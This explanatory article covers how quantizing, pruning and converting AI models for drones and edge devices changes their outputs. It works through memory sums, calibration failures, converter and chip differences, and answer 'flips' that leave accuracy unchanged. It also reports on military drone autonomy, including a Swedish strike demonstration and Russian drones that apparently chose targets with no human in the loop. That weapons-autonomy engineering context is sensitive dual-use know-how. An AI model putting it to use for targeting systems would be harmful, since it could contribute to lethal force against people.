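# How quantizing and compressing AI models for drones and edge devices changes their behavior

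## Why must a model be made smaller to run on a drone?

Model compression turns a trained AI model into a smaller or faster version that behaves much like the original. Engineers compress models for devices with little memory and a small battery, such as phones, security cameras and drones. The compressed model's parameters differ from the original's, so it gives different answers on some inputs.

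A team might use a desktop machine, whose graphics card draws a few hundred watts, to train a model that finds vehicles in aerial video. They test the model on several thousand images, and it finds 90% of the vehicles. Then they convert it to run inside a drone, on a 15-watt computer smaller than a playing card. The conversion rounds the model's numbers and may delete some of them. Because the team measured the 90% before the conversion, they won't know how the converted model performs until they test it too. It may do just as well, or it may find as many vehicles but miss different ones.

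The *full model* is the model as trained and usually as tested, with its numbers stored at 16 or 32 bits. A *compressed model* is a version of it that engineers have made smaller or faster. The *fielded artifact* is the exact compressed file together with the software, settings and chip that run it on the device.

### The memory sum

A neural network is a very long series of multiplications and additions. The *weights* are the numbers it multiplies by, which are set during training and then stay fixed. The *activations* are the intermediate results, which the computer calculates again for every image or sentence. Both take up memory while the model runs, and every operation uses energy and time. The time from input to answer is called the *latency*.

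There are three common ways to cut these costs, and engineers often combine them:

- *Quantization* stores or computes the numbers with fewer bits, which rounds each one to one of a small set of values. The number of bits is the *bit width*. A 16-bit code has 65,536 possible values and a 4-bit code has 16, so someone has to choose which range those few values will cover, often by running sample data through the model (*range calibration*).
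- *Pruning* removes weights, channels or whole layers that seem to matter little.
- *Distillation* trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher.

The effect of quantization on memory is easy to work out. Take a language model with 8 billion weights. At 16 bits each weight needs two bytes:

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 16 \text{ GB}$$

At 4 bits each weight needs half a byte, which suggests 4 GB. The real figure is a little higher, because sixteen values cannot cover all the weights of a large model well. The usual remedy is to split the weights into small blocks and store a *scale* with each block, a number that converts the 4-bit codes back into ordinary values. With one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, the scales add half a bit per weight:

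$$8 \times 10^9 \times \frac{4 + 0.5}{8} \text{ bytes} = 4.5 \text{ GB}$$

Blocks of 128 weights would reduce the total to about 4.1 GB, but the compressed values would match the original weights less closely. Neither figure includes the activations, the operating system, the camera software or a language model's working record of the text so far.

NVIDIA's Jetson modules are the chips that militaries deploy most widely for computing on the device itself, or "at the edge", according to *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 paper from GovAI, a research institute for AI governance. The memory and power figures below are NVIDIA's own. They come from its specification table for the Orin series, and from its sales page and list of modules for the larger and newer Thor series. The last two columns apply the sum above.

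| Module | Memory | Power | 8 billion weights at 16 bits | The same at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano 4GB | 4 GB | 7–25 W | Too big | Too big |
| Orin Nano 8GB | 8 GB | 7–25 W | Too big | Fits, 3.5 GB to spare |
| Orin NX 8GB | 8 GB | 10–40 W | Too big | Fits, 3.5 GB to spare |
| Orin NX 16GB | 16 GB | 10–40 W | Nothing to spare, so unusable | Fits |
| AGX Orin | 32 or 64 GB | 15–60 W | Fits | Fits |
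| Thor T4000 | 64 GB | 40–70 W | Fits | Fits |
| Thor T5000 | 128 GB | 40–130 W | Fits | Fits |

Some Jetsons could hold the full model, but they and the batteries they need are hard to fit on a small drone. Powerful chips require batteries too large and heavy for lightweight drones, as CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, has explained. In August 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced a successor to its entry-level module, the Orin Nano 2, with delivery drones among its intended uses. It is twice as fast as its predecessor but has the same 8 GB of memory, and it should go on sale in the first half of 2027.

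Price is another reason to reduce memory use, even for developers who could afford a larger computer. When NVIDIA announced two mid-range Thor modules with 16 and 32 GB of memory, due in early 2027, it cited high memory prices as a reason to choose a lower-end module. It also described robotics firms that had cut their software's memory use by up to 15 GB, which let them replace a 64 GB module with a 32 GB one. Those savings came from the whole software stack, and some may not have involved the model at all.

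Even on a module with enough memory for the uncompressed model, a smaller version runs faster. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read essentially all the weights from memory. The 8 GB Orin Nano can read 102 GB per second, which limits a 4.5 GB, 4-bit model to about 23 tokens a second, however fast the processor is. The AGX Orin reads about 205 GB per second and could hold the 16-bit version, but would be limited to about 13 tokens a second, compared with 45 for the 4-bit version. Actual speeds are lower than these limits, but a threefold gain is still valuable on a moving aircraft.

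### Why not leave the model on the ground?

A drone could send its pictures to a large computer elsewhere and wait for the answer, and in peacetime that often works well. In *Cloud, Edge, or Split?*, Azimi, Farahani and colleagues (2026) tested this with a *vision-language model*, which takes an image and a written question and writes an answer. They used SmolVLM-256M, which is tiny for its kind at 256 million weights, and measured it running entirely on a Jetson, entirely on a server, and split between the two. In the split version, the Jetson turned the image into a compact set of numbers, rounded to 8 bits, and the server used them to write the answer. The images showed power lines and damaged bridges, and the network speeds came from a recorded 4G trace.

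Their average times from image to answer were:

| Where the model ran | Poor link (2.1 Mbps) | Moderate link (43.5 Mbps) | Good link (65 Mbps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On board | 2.77 s | 2.73 s | 2.73 s |
| Split | 3.59 s | 2.19 s | 2.17 s |
| Server | 3.87 s | 0.83 s | 0.77 s |

Running the model on the server was much faster with a decent link, but with a poor one, running it on the drone was faster by about a second. Splitting the work between them was never fastest, but it cut the drone's battery use from about 26 joules per question to 15 and roughly halved the peak graphics memory needed on board.

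The poor link in this experiment was a weak phone signal, though. In war, an enemy can jam the link and keep it down, so the server's answer never arrives. The split version fails in the same way. This is the main reason militaries want computation on board. GovAI expects the most sophisticated models to depend on outside computing power, over links that an enemy can jam or exploit, while smaller models avoid this weakness by running on the drone but have narrower abilities.

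A small drone flying at an ordinary 20 metres per second covers about 55 metres in the 2.7 seconds shown in the onboard row, even though that model has only one-thirtieth as many weights as the 8-billion-weight one. Azimi and colleagues did not check whether the answers were right, and leave accuracy to future work. Their figures show why someone would want to shrink a drone's model, but not how shrinking it affects its answers.

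### What drones carry now

Most of the AI on today's drones is much simpler than a vision-language model. In Ukraine, AI improves particular drone functions, such as recognizing and tracking targets or navigating the last stretch of a flight, but does not make the drones fully autonomous, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* found in August 2026 that American drones still need a lot of attention from their pilots.

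Drones usually recognize targets with an *object detector*, which takes an image and returns a set of boxes, each with a label ("truck") and a confidence between 0 and 1. It cannot answer a question or follow an instruction. YOLOv8 Nano, one of the smallest detectors in the popular YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, has about 3 million weights. At 16 bits per weight, it takes up about 6 megabytes, so any module in the table could hold hundreds of copies.

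Engineers quantize detectors for speed and battery life rather than to fit them in memory. *A Performance Analysis of You Only Look Once Models* (2025) reports that YOLOv8 Nano ran at 52 frames a second on a Jetson Orin NX and at 65 after quantization to 8 bits, which cut the time per frame from about 19 milliseconds to 15. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobbyist computer, the detectors could not keep up with live video.

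A few milliseconds of delay can matter on a drone. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the software firm Scaleout, describes the engineering behind a strike demonstration in Sweden in early 2026. A drone with a Jetson Orin Nano flew over a snow-covered range at Karlskoga, used YOLOv8 Nano to detect military vehicles, ranked them and steered at the highest-ranked one. Scaleout's engineers set a limit of 30 milliseconds per frame, because at 20 metres per second the drone covers 60 centimetres in that time, and the error in a target's estimated position grows with the delay. They report staying at about 30 milliseconds throughout.

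Accounts differ on how much human control remained. Scaleout describes a mission with no network connection and no operator in the loop during the pursuit. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the system relied on a map drawn by humans. A Ukrainian summary of that article, InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), reports a pilot on standby and an unbroken data link throughout the exercise. These accounts are compatible if the link was a safeguard that the software never used.

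Scaleout's only detail about compression is that the models were "TensorRT-optimised". TensorRT is NVIDIA's tool for rebuilding a trained network as a program for one particular chip, and it can keep the original precision or lower it to 16 or 8 bits. Scaleout does not state which it chose, or publish how often the detector missed a vehicle or reported one that wasn't there, before or after the conversion. The team did fly the deployed model itself, in fog and at −18 °C, and learned more than they would have from a desktop test, but a successful demonstration is still a small sample.

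Scaleout describes a system that averages its position estimates, giving more weight to high-confidence detections. After losing a target, the system resumes steering only when a new detection passes a confidence threshold. A conversion that slightly changed the confidence values but none of the labels could therefore still change when the drone turns towards something. Scaleout's platform can also send new models to a whole swarm without manual work. Each update puts a new model into use, and whether it needs a new test is a question for weapons reviewers.

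Much less is public about the models in Russian drones. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The fullest public accounts, Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), draw on a New York Times investigation. Ukrainian experts who examined wreckage from this and similar attacks found cameras and Jetson Orin computers, but no antennas through which an operator could have steered the drones. They believe an operator set the general destination and the software picked the final target, probably propane tanks. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts think these are the first deaths Russia has caused with no human in the loop.

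The computer was unencrypted, so the Ukrainians could view the stored terrain images and read code that listed the kinds of target. Someone in Ukraine may know exactly which model was on board, but the published accounts don't give its architecture, number of weights or bit width. Meduza puts the price of the computers at a few hundred dollars, which suggests one of the smaller modules at the top of the table above. A small detector would match the description, but that is a guess based on the hardware. There is no public evidence that compression played any part in the deaths. According to DroneXL, the drone failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there.

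### Larger models are on their way

Vision-language models and other general-purpose models are only starting to reach drones. In a closed military test described by TechSpot, the American startup Scout AI used a model with more than 100 billion weights to plan the mission. That model sent orders to models of about 10 billion weights on a ground vehicle and on drones, and one of the drones destroyed the target. Ten billion weights take up 20 GB at 16 bits and about 5.6 GB at 4 bits, so a builder who wants to run a model of that size on a module with 8 GB of memory has to quantize it heavily or pick a different model.

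GovAI's paper finds that small, narrow models respond quickly but cannot handle many of the complex decisions on a battlefield. Large general-purpose models can reason about context, but they have not proved reliable in changing conditions and are too slow for many of a drone's tasks. GovAI therefore expects sophisticated autonomy to appear first through computers outside the drone and on small numbers of large, expensive aircraft, while cheap mass-produced drones have less sophisticated autonomy.

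It forecasts that systems as capable as today's frontier AI are at least one to three years from fitting on board most drones. This assumes that current hardware limits and trends in model efficiency hold, and it covers only whether the drone could physically carry the model. Fighting well with the model would also take progress in its speed and its performance on the drone's actual tasks. Compression will still be needed in three years to fit the newest abilities on a small drone, because frontier models will be larger by then.

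GovAI adds that the leading American AI companies keep their weights private, put little effort into models that run outside data centres, and may refuse to let their models into combat zones where an enemy could steal them. That leaves drone builders with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and alter, and the best of these come from China. Builders then compress these models without the involvement of the companies that trained and tested them for other purposes and on other hardware.

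## How does quantization change what a model computes?

The arithmetic of quantization is easy enough to do by hand, and four weights are enough to show most of what can go wrong.

### Rounding four weights

*Uniform quantization*, the most common kind, uses evenly spaced values, and the gap between neighbours is the scale, $s$. To quantize a number $x$ at 4 bits, the software divides it by the scale, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and clips it to the range of available codes. Multiplying the code by the scale gives back an approximation of the original:

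$$q = \text{clip}\left(\text{round}\left(\frac{x}{s}\right),\,-7,\,7\right) \qquad \hat{x} = s \times q$$

The file stores the code $q$, and the model computes with $\hat{x}$. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) also describes a version that adds an offset for numbers not centred on zero.

A simple way to set the scale, used in *Quantization Range Estimation for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), is to divide the absolute value of the largest weight by the largest code. If the largest code is 7, a group with the weights 0.12, −0.53, 0.07 and 0.91 has a scale of 0.91 ÷ 7 = 0.13. Adding an unusually large weight of 3.64 to the group raises the scale to 3.64 ÷ 7 = 0.52.

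| Original weight | Code at scale 0.13 | New value | Code at scale 0.52 | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.53 | −4 | −0.52 | −1 | −0.52 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.91 | 7 | 0.91 | 2 | 1.04 |
| 3.64 | not in the group | – | 7 | 3.64 |

Without the outlier, quantization barely changes the weights, although it rounds 0.12 and 0.07 to the same number. With the outlier, it rounds both to zero, which has the same effect as pruning them, and changes 0.91 to 1.04.

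An engineer could instead keep the scale at 0.13 and clip the outlier to 0.91, a quarter of its true size. Coarse steps cause *rounding error* of at most half a step, while cutting off large values causes *clipping error*, which has no upper limit. Widening the range reduces clipping error but increases rounding error.

Outliers do less harm when each scale covers fewer weights. A layer can have one scale for all its weights, one for each output channel, or one for each small group, such as the blocks of 32 or 128 in the memory calculation above. If the 3.64 were in a different group, the other four weights would keep their finer steps. Using more scales takes extra memory and makes the calculations on the chip more complicated. In 2021, Nagel and colleagues found that a single scale per layer was still the most common choice because it was the easiest to build into hardware.

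### Weights only, or activations as well

Compressed language models often have 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. The chip reads the 4-bit weights from memory, converts them back to 16-bit numbers and multiplies them by the activations, as it would in the uncompressed model. This *weight-only* quantization reduces memory use and the time spent reading weights, but not the amount of multiplication.

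For detectors, engineers usually quantize both the weights and the activations to 8-bit whole numbers, a format called INT8. According to Nagel and colleagues, going from 32 bits to 8 cuts memory use by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. The chip sums the products of weights and activations in 32 bits, then rescales the total and rounds it to 8 bits for the next layer. Every layer therefore adds a rounding error on top of the errors in the weights.

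Quantization can speed a model up or slow it down, depending on the chip. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran one 8-bit image classifier on several processors. It was 2.1 times as fast as the 32-bit version on the main processor of a Jetson AGX Orin, which has an instruction for summing 8-bit products. On an older ARM processor without that instruction, it was 1.65 times slower than the 32-bit version.

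The quantization range is harder to set for activations than for weights, because the largest weight can be read from the model file, while the largest activation depends on the camera input.

### Choosing a range for the activations

*Dynamic* quantization recalculates the range for every input, which takes time. *Static* quantization sets the range in advance by range calibration, and is the usual choice when speed matters. In *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) tested both on five sizes of the detector YOLO12. They measured mean average precision, which rises when a detector finds more objects, places its boxes more accurately and raises fewer false alarms. Static 8-bit versions lost between 2.7 and 7.2 points, and the smallest model, the size most likely to run on a drone, lost the most.

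The dynamic versions' scores matched the 32-bit model's to four decimal places at all five sizes. Even the 16-bit versions' scores differed from it in the fourth decimal place at four of the five sizes, so the dynamic conversion may have left most of the detector unquantized.

Range calibration also needs a rule for turning sample activations into a range, and a poor choice can ruin a detector. *Min-max* takes the smallest and largest values in the sample. Other rules, which *Cat* (2025) summarizes, discard the most extreme values or search for the range that best reproduces the original outputs. A *moving average* blends each new batch's range into a running figure.

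Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Moving Like a Human*, describe a person detector that the University of Tartu and an Estonian company built for small camera drones. The drone follows one person using a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, a computer far weaker than any Jetson. The network has just 21,941 weights. The team quantized it to 8 bits twice, with the same weights and different range calibration:

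| Version | Average precision, 25% overlap | Average precision, 50% overlap | File size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.702 | 0.441 | 112 KiB |
| 8-bit, min-max | 0.694 | 0.434 | 73 KiB |
| 8-bit, moving average (the library's default) | 0.361 | 0.063 | 73 KiB |

The overlap is the area that the detector's box shares with the true box, as a percentage of the total area the two boxes cover. With a 25% threshold, a box that fits the object loosely still counts as a detection.

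The fault lay in how the detector reports size. One of its outputs, $S$, is the logarithm of the box's size, and the software converts it to pixels as $8e^S$. Most people in the footage are far away, so $S$ is usually low, but it is occasionally high when someone is close. In the library's moving average each new batch counts for only 5%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $S$ normally peaks at 1.5 and that one batch includes a close-up with a value of 2.5. The top of the range moves only to

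$$0.95 \times 1.5 + 0.05 \times 2.5 = 1.55$$

and drifts back down with the next ordinary batches. In flight, the quantized model clips every larger value. A person who is 97 pixels tall ($8e^{2.5}$) gets a box 38 pixels tall ($8e^{1.55}$). If the width shrinks in proportion, even a perfectly centred box covers only 15% of the true one, so it counts as a miss.

No error message appeared. The bad file had the same size as the good one, loaded normally and contained the same trained weights. The team could see the fault because they had scored the 32-bit model on the same clips.

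Adding more sample data can make this worse. Jafari and colleagues also tested a variant of the detector that carries information from one frame to the next. With the moving average, it scored 0.274 after range calibration on 40 clips but only 0.228 after calibration on 100 longer ones, because each ordinary batch pulled the range further from the rare large values. The standard procedure also gave this variant an empty memory at every step, as if each frame were the first of the flight. After the team fixed both problems, it scored 0.543, compared with 0.548 at full precision.

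This was a civilian project, but its task is close to that of a small military drone. The team's good 8-bit version scored 0.462 on 1,000 videos from the Ukrainian Drone Force's Telegram channel. They gave no score for the bad version on those videos, so how much the fault would lower the score on war footage is unknown.

However, min-max is not always the better rule. Shin quantized part of DETR, a larger detector, with min-max ranges from 100 images, and its mean average precision fell from 0.42 to 0.27. A compiler from the chipmaker DEEPX, which uses a moving average, quantized more of the same network with no measurable loss. Shin's explanation is that a single odd image can stretch a min-max range, as the 3.64 stretched the scale above. The two tools also sized the sample images differently, so the gap in precision may not come entirely from the range rule. Still, the result is consistent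 with the Tartu case, where the detector needed the extreme values because they came from people close to the camera. In DETR, such values seem to have been mostly a nuisance. A builder can only find out whether a model needs its extreme values by testing it after quantization.

Even with the rule fixed, the choice of sample images affects the model's output. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) built two 8-bit versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using the same recipe but a different set of 256 sample images for each. The two versions gave different answers on 3.4% of 7,854 test images. Karimov and colleagues replaced half of their 1,000 sample images with noisy or blurred ones. This made almost no difference to four of their detectors, but the largest lost another 1.7 points on clean images.

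### What GPTQ and AWQ try to preserve

*Up or Down?* (2020) showed that it can be better to round some weights away from their nearest value. For example, suppose the inputs to the first and third of the four weights in the table are 1 and the other two inputs are 0. The original layer computes 0.12 + 0.07 = 0.19. With both weights rounded to their nearest value, 0.13, it computes 0.26. Rounding the 0.07 down to 0 instead gives 0.13, which is slightly closer to 0.19, even though 0 is further from 0.07 than 0.13 is.

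GPTQ, a popular method for language models, builds on this. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, run sample text through the model, record the inputs $X$ that reach each layer, and look for quantized weights $\hat{W}$ that change the layer's output as little as possible:

$$\min_{\hat{W}} \; \lVert WX - \hat{W}X \rVert^2$$

GPTQ rounds the weights one at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for each error. In the example, rounding 0.12 to 0.13 overshoots by 0.01. If the first and third inputs always rise together in the sample, GPTQ subtracts that 0.01 from the third weight, leaving 0.06. Dividing 0.06 by the scale gives 0.46, which rounds to zero and produces the better answer of 0.13. A real layer has thousands of weights, which leaves far more room for such corrections. Frantar and colleagues quantized a model with 175 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits in about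 four hours on one graphics chip, with little loss in how well it predicted text.

*AWQ* (2023), short for activation-aware weight quantization, is based on the observation that some weights matter much more than others because their inputs are large. *On-Device Qwen2.5* (2025), which used the method on a small edge board, reports that about 1% of weights have a significant effect. AWQ reduces the rounding error for these weights by scaling them up before rounding and scaling their inputs down to match. Suppose the 0.07 weight is one of them. Doubling it gives 0.14, which rounds to 0.13. Since its input is halved, the layer behaves as if the weight were 0.065, so the error falls from 0.06 to 0.005. The group's largest weight is still 0.91, so the scale and the other weights don't change.

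Both methods quantize only the model's weights and aim to keep each layer's output close to the original on ordinary sample data. Neither checks the model's final answers, its confidence or what it refuses to do, so these are preserved only if the layers' outputs stay close enough.

Developers can also quantize a model during training. The software rounds the weights and activations at every training step, and the network learns to work with the rounded values. Nagel and colleagues recommend this mainly for low bit widths, since quantizing after training is usually enough at 8 bits. Quantizing during training takes labelled data and more computing, and it produces newly trained weights rather than a rounded copy of the tested ones. It also doesn't protect against bad range calibration. The Tartu detector had been trained this way before the library's default halved its score.

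Engineers often simulate quantization on a desktop machine by rounding the numbers and then calculating at full precision, which is convenient for comparing methods. Nagel and colleagues warn that results on the real device may differ from the simulation, sometimes because a layer isn't quantized on the chip the way it was in the simulation.

### How a rounding error reaches the answer

Each layer passes its errors to the next, where they can shrink or grow. Many networks set negative activations to zero, so an error in a negative number often disappears. Errors in a long sum partly cancel. Rounding between layers can remove a small error or enlarge it. At a scale of 0.13, for example, an activation of 0.19 rounds to 0.13 and one of 0.20 rounds to 0.26, so a difference of 0.01 becomes 0.13.

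Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, tracked small errors through a 12-layer image classifier. They ran the unquantized network on one Raspberry Pi with two different sets of arithmetic routines and counted how many of the 23 bits after each number's leading digit matched. The average rose from 2.6 bits after the first layer to 15.3 at the output, and both runs gave each of the 1,000 images the same label. Quantization changes the numbers much more, and the 8-bit version of the network labeled 27 of the 1,000 images differently.

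Whether an error changes the answer depends on the *margin*, the gap between the model's scores for its first and second choices. If "truck" scores 2.10 and "car" 2.05, lowering "truck" by 0.03 and raising "car" by 0.03 puts "car" first. With a margin of 2, errors of that size would not change the answer.

In a language model, one changed token can change all the text that follows. *The Integer Alibi* (Chen, 2026) tested an 8-bit language model on one graphics card, changing only the routine that multiplies its matrices. Given identical inputs, the two routines' outputs for a layer never differed by more than one step of the 16-bit number format. Yet when both versions answered 64 prompts, no pair of answers matched from beginning to end. The differences arose mostly where two candidate tokens had nearly equal scores. Each version gave exactly the same text in repeated runs, so the differences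 were not due to random variation between runs.

### From the training computer to the aircraft

Developers usually train models in PyTorch, a programming framework, but drones seldom run it directly. They first *export* the model as a fixed list of operations, often in an exchange format called ONNX. A converter then rewrites this list for the software on the device, and a compiler turns it into a program for a specific chip.

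Converters routinely rewrite a model by merging neighbouring operations, which is mathematically neutral at full precision but changes the weights that the quantizer rounds. If the device's software doesn't support an operation, someone has to replace it. *AIPC* (2026), about a system that uses AI agents to prepare models for Qualcomm chips, calls this "model surgery" and accepts replacements that are only approximately equivalent. A later paper of the same name, *AIPC* (2026), lists all-zero outputs, data in the wrong order, and numbers that drift after quantization as faults that can remain after a conversion finishes without reporting an error. Rane cites a survey by Jajal and colleagues in which about a third of ONNX converter failures involved a model that computed the wrong thing.

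Converting a model rarely changes its answers if the conversion works as intended and the numbers stay at 32 bits. Rane made 34 such conversions of five public models with four widely used converters, and no answers changed. However, TensorRT, the NVIDIA tool that Scaleout used for its strike drone, allows a shortened number format called TF32 by default, and that alone changed 9 of 7,854 answers from one classifier. At 8 bits, the choice of converter can matter enormously. For the classifier EfficientNet, one converter's 8-bit version changed 17% of the answers and TensorRT's changed 98%. Any accuracy check would catch a failure that large, but the gap shows that knowing a model was converted to 8 bits is not enough to predict its behavior. Rane followed each tool's documented instructions, and an experienced engineer would probably get better results.

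The code around the network can also change the answers. Shin found that resizing the images differently lowered a classifier's accuracy by 1.07 points, about nine times the loss from quantizing it. Detectors propose many overlapping boxes, so the software must discard duplicates after the network runs. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) traced disagreements between a processor and a graphics chip to this step. The networks' outputs were nearly identical, but the two systems ordered tied boxes differently and so kept different ones. Sorting the boxes by score and position before this step restored the agreement.

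A compiler such as TensorRT also chooses the routine that runs each operation on the chip. *Energy-efficient operation of neural operators for virtual sensing* (2026) notes, based on TensorRT's documentation, that a compiled program generally repeats its own results, but a later build may use different routines. Rebuilding a detector after an ordinary software update could therefore change some of its outputs, even if the model is unchanged.

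Chips with their own quantization software can also mishandle a correctly quantized model without reporting an error. Shin compiled and ran such a classifier on a Qualcomm AI chip, but the chip's software ignored the scales in the file, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. Using Qualcomm's own quantizer restored it to 73.5%. DEEPX's compiler rejected a similar file, which is inconvenient but much safer.

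The same quantized model file can give different answers on two chips that both run it correctly. Shin ran one 8-bit ResNet-50, with its scales fixed, on five pairs of processors and compared their answers on 1,000 images. The answers matched on all 1,000 images for the pair that shared an arithmetic routine, and on 958 to 965 images for the other four pairs. One of those four was the CPU and GPU of a single Jetson AGX Orin module, whose answers differed on 39 images. At 32 bits, the answers matched on every image for all five pairs.

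Chen's experiment explains why this happens even though whole-number arithmetic is exact. The routines get the same total, since whole numbers can be added in any order, but they differ in how they rescale and round it for the next layer. Chen restored exact agreement on one graphics card by restricting the scales to powers of two, which makes the rescaling exact. When Shin tried this between a desktop processor and a Raspberry Pi, the number of images on which they agreed fell from 958 to 919 or fewer.

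Contrary to Shin's main result, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found that two 8-bit classifiers each gave bit-identical outputs on a Raspberry Pi 4 and a Pi 5, whose processors use different instructions for 8-bit sums. ARM hardware alone does not guarantee this, because Shin found different outputs on two boards that both have ARM processors. The studies' results most likely differ because of the software. Shin used ONNX Runtime, while the Raspberry Pis ran TensorFlow Lite, whose routines for the two processors appear to rescale and round in the same way.

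Many test computers have x86 processors. On older ones, a common instruction adds two products of 8-bit numbers and stores the sum as a 16-bit number that cannot exceed 32,767. A sum such as 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 = 36,900 is therefore stored as 32,767. Which sums exceed the limit depends on how the routine pairs the numbers. As a result, a desktop test can produce different results from an ARM-based drone running the same 8-bit file.

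*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) compared a 16-bit language model's internal values on several NVIDIA data-centre chips. The values were identical on chips of the same generation and differed only between generations. Nobody seems to have published the same check on a fleet of drones, but the result suggests that testing one drone can stand in for testing others with the same chip, software and settings.

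The *batch size*, the number of inputs a chip processes at once, usually differs between test and flight. A desktop test may process 32 images at a time to save time, while a drone processes each frame as it arrives. Changing the batch size can change the order of floating-point additions, and therefore the rounding. Rane found that the 32-bit models gave the same answers with batches of 1 and 32. For language models, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, found slight shifts in two programs when they increased the batch size from one prompt to four.

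The program that runs a language model had a much larger effect. Pape and colleagues gave five such programs the same 16-bit weights, prompts and graphics card, and had each always pick the most likely token. One reasoning model scored 78.5% on a set of school maths problems in the reference software and 61.9% in Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers. Rounding caused only part of the difference, because the programs also have different default settings for processing token scores before they pick a token. Pape and colleagues also went through 35,000 machine-learning publications and found that researchers rarely report which program they used.

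A model can also run on the wrong hardware without anyone noticing, unless they measure its speed. In one of Shin's tests, the software listed TensorRT as available but ran the model on the main processor because it could not find a library file. Each image took 11.8 milliseconds instead of 0.4. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra had to discard a set of runs after a similar switch.

### Why "the 4-bit version" does not identify an artifact

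The weights can have the same bit width in files that differ in nearly everything else. Jonna, Namgung and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeVLN*, took a model with 8 billion weights that follows written directions through a building, quantized it to 4 bits in three formats, and ran each on a Jetson Orin NX with 16 GB of memory. The figures for energy are per navigation step:

| 4-bit format and software | Model size | Peak memory | Energy |
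|---|---|---|---|
| INT4, PyTorch | 7.68 GB | 15.85 GB | 419.7 J |
| NF4, PyTorch | 7.68 GB | 14.70 GB | 19.3 J |
| IQ4_NL, llama.cpp | 7.94 GB | 11.35 GB | 11.4 J |

Of the three formats, the most energy-efficient used about one thirty-seventh as much energy as the least efficient. It was also the largest, so a buyer could not have used bit width or size to choose the best format for a battery-powered device.

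All three are also much larger than the 4.5 GB that the memory sum gives for 8 billion weights at 4 bits. Jonna and colleagues quantized only 5.7 billion of the weights and left the rest at 16 bits, including the part that processes images. Counting 4.5 bits for each quantized weight and 16 for the others gives

$$\frac{5.7 \times 4.5 + 2.33 \times 16}{8} \approx 7.9 \text{ GB}$$

so this "4-bit" model averages nearly 8 bits per weight. A module with 8 GB of memory could not run it, although the simple sum leaves 3.5 GB to spare.

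Two teams that each report a 4-bit version of the same model may have used different methods, sample data and group sizes, and left different layers unquantized. Their versions can differ in which questions they get wrong and even which requests they refuse. The two 8-bit Tartu files have the same weights, bit width and file size, but one detector scores half as much as the other.

To identify the fielded artifact, a tester would need to record a cryptographic fingerprint of the compiled file, the versions and settings of the software that runs it, the code that prepares the images and cleans up the results, and the chip. The fingerprint alone isn't enough, because the two processors in Shin's Jetson used the same model file but gave different results on 39 images. Reproducing the artifact would also require the quantization method and the sample data.

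## How can accuracy stay the same while answers change?

Suppose a full model gets 800 of 1,000 test cases right. Its compressed version gets 40 of those 800 wrong, but it also gets 40 cases right that the full model got wrong:

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model right | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Full model wrong | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

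Both models score 80%, but on 80 cases, or 8%, one model is right and the other is wrong. Each of these cases is called a *flip*. The flip rate is the gains plus the losses, while the change in accuracy is the gains minus the losses, which is zero here. Someone who sees only the two accuracy figures cannot tell that compression changed any answers.

The 160 cases that both models get wrong can include further changes. If the full model labels a tractor as a tank and the compressed one labels it as a bus, the answer has changed, but this isn't a flip because both answers are wrong. Some researchers count these changes too, which makes their figures higher.

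Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) coined the term "flips" in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They quantized chat models with 6 to 70 billion weights and compared them with the 16-bit originals on seven sets of questions. Across six quantization methods, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one method, which used 16-bit activations and 8-bit weights, caused almost no flips. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised their figures for multiple-choice questions by roughly 20 to 40%.

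Pruning produced the same pattern. As the last layers of a 13-billion-weight model were removed one by one, accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam, hardly changed at first, while flips rose almost in a straight line. Removing individual weights also increased flips steadily with little effect on accuracy.

### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

It is odd that the gains and losses are so close, because random damage to the model should turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. The full model in the table has four times as many right answers as wrong ones. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer also makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer corrects it.

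Dutta and colleagues explain this through the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices, which tends to be smaller when the model is wrong. Rounding errors therefore change wrong answers more often than right ones. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on MMLU, the gap averaged 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. After one 4-bit conversion, 5.0% of its right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones.

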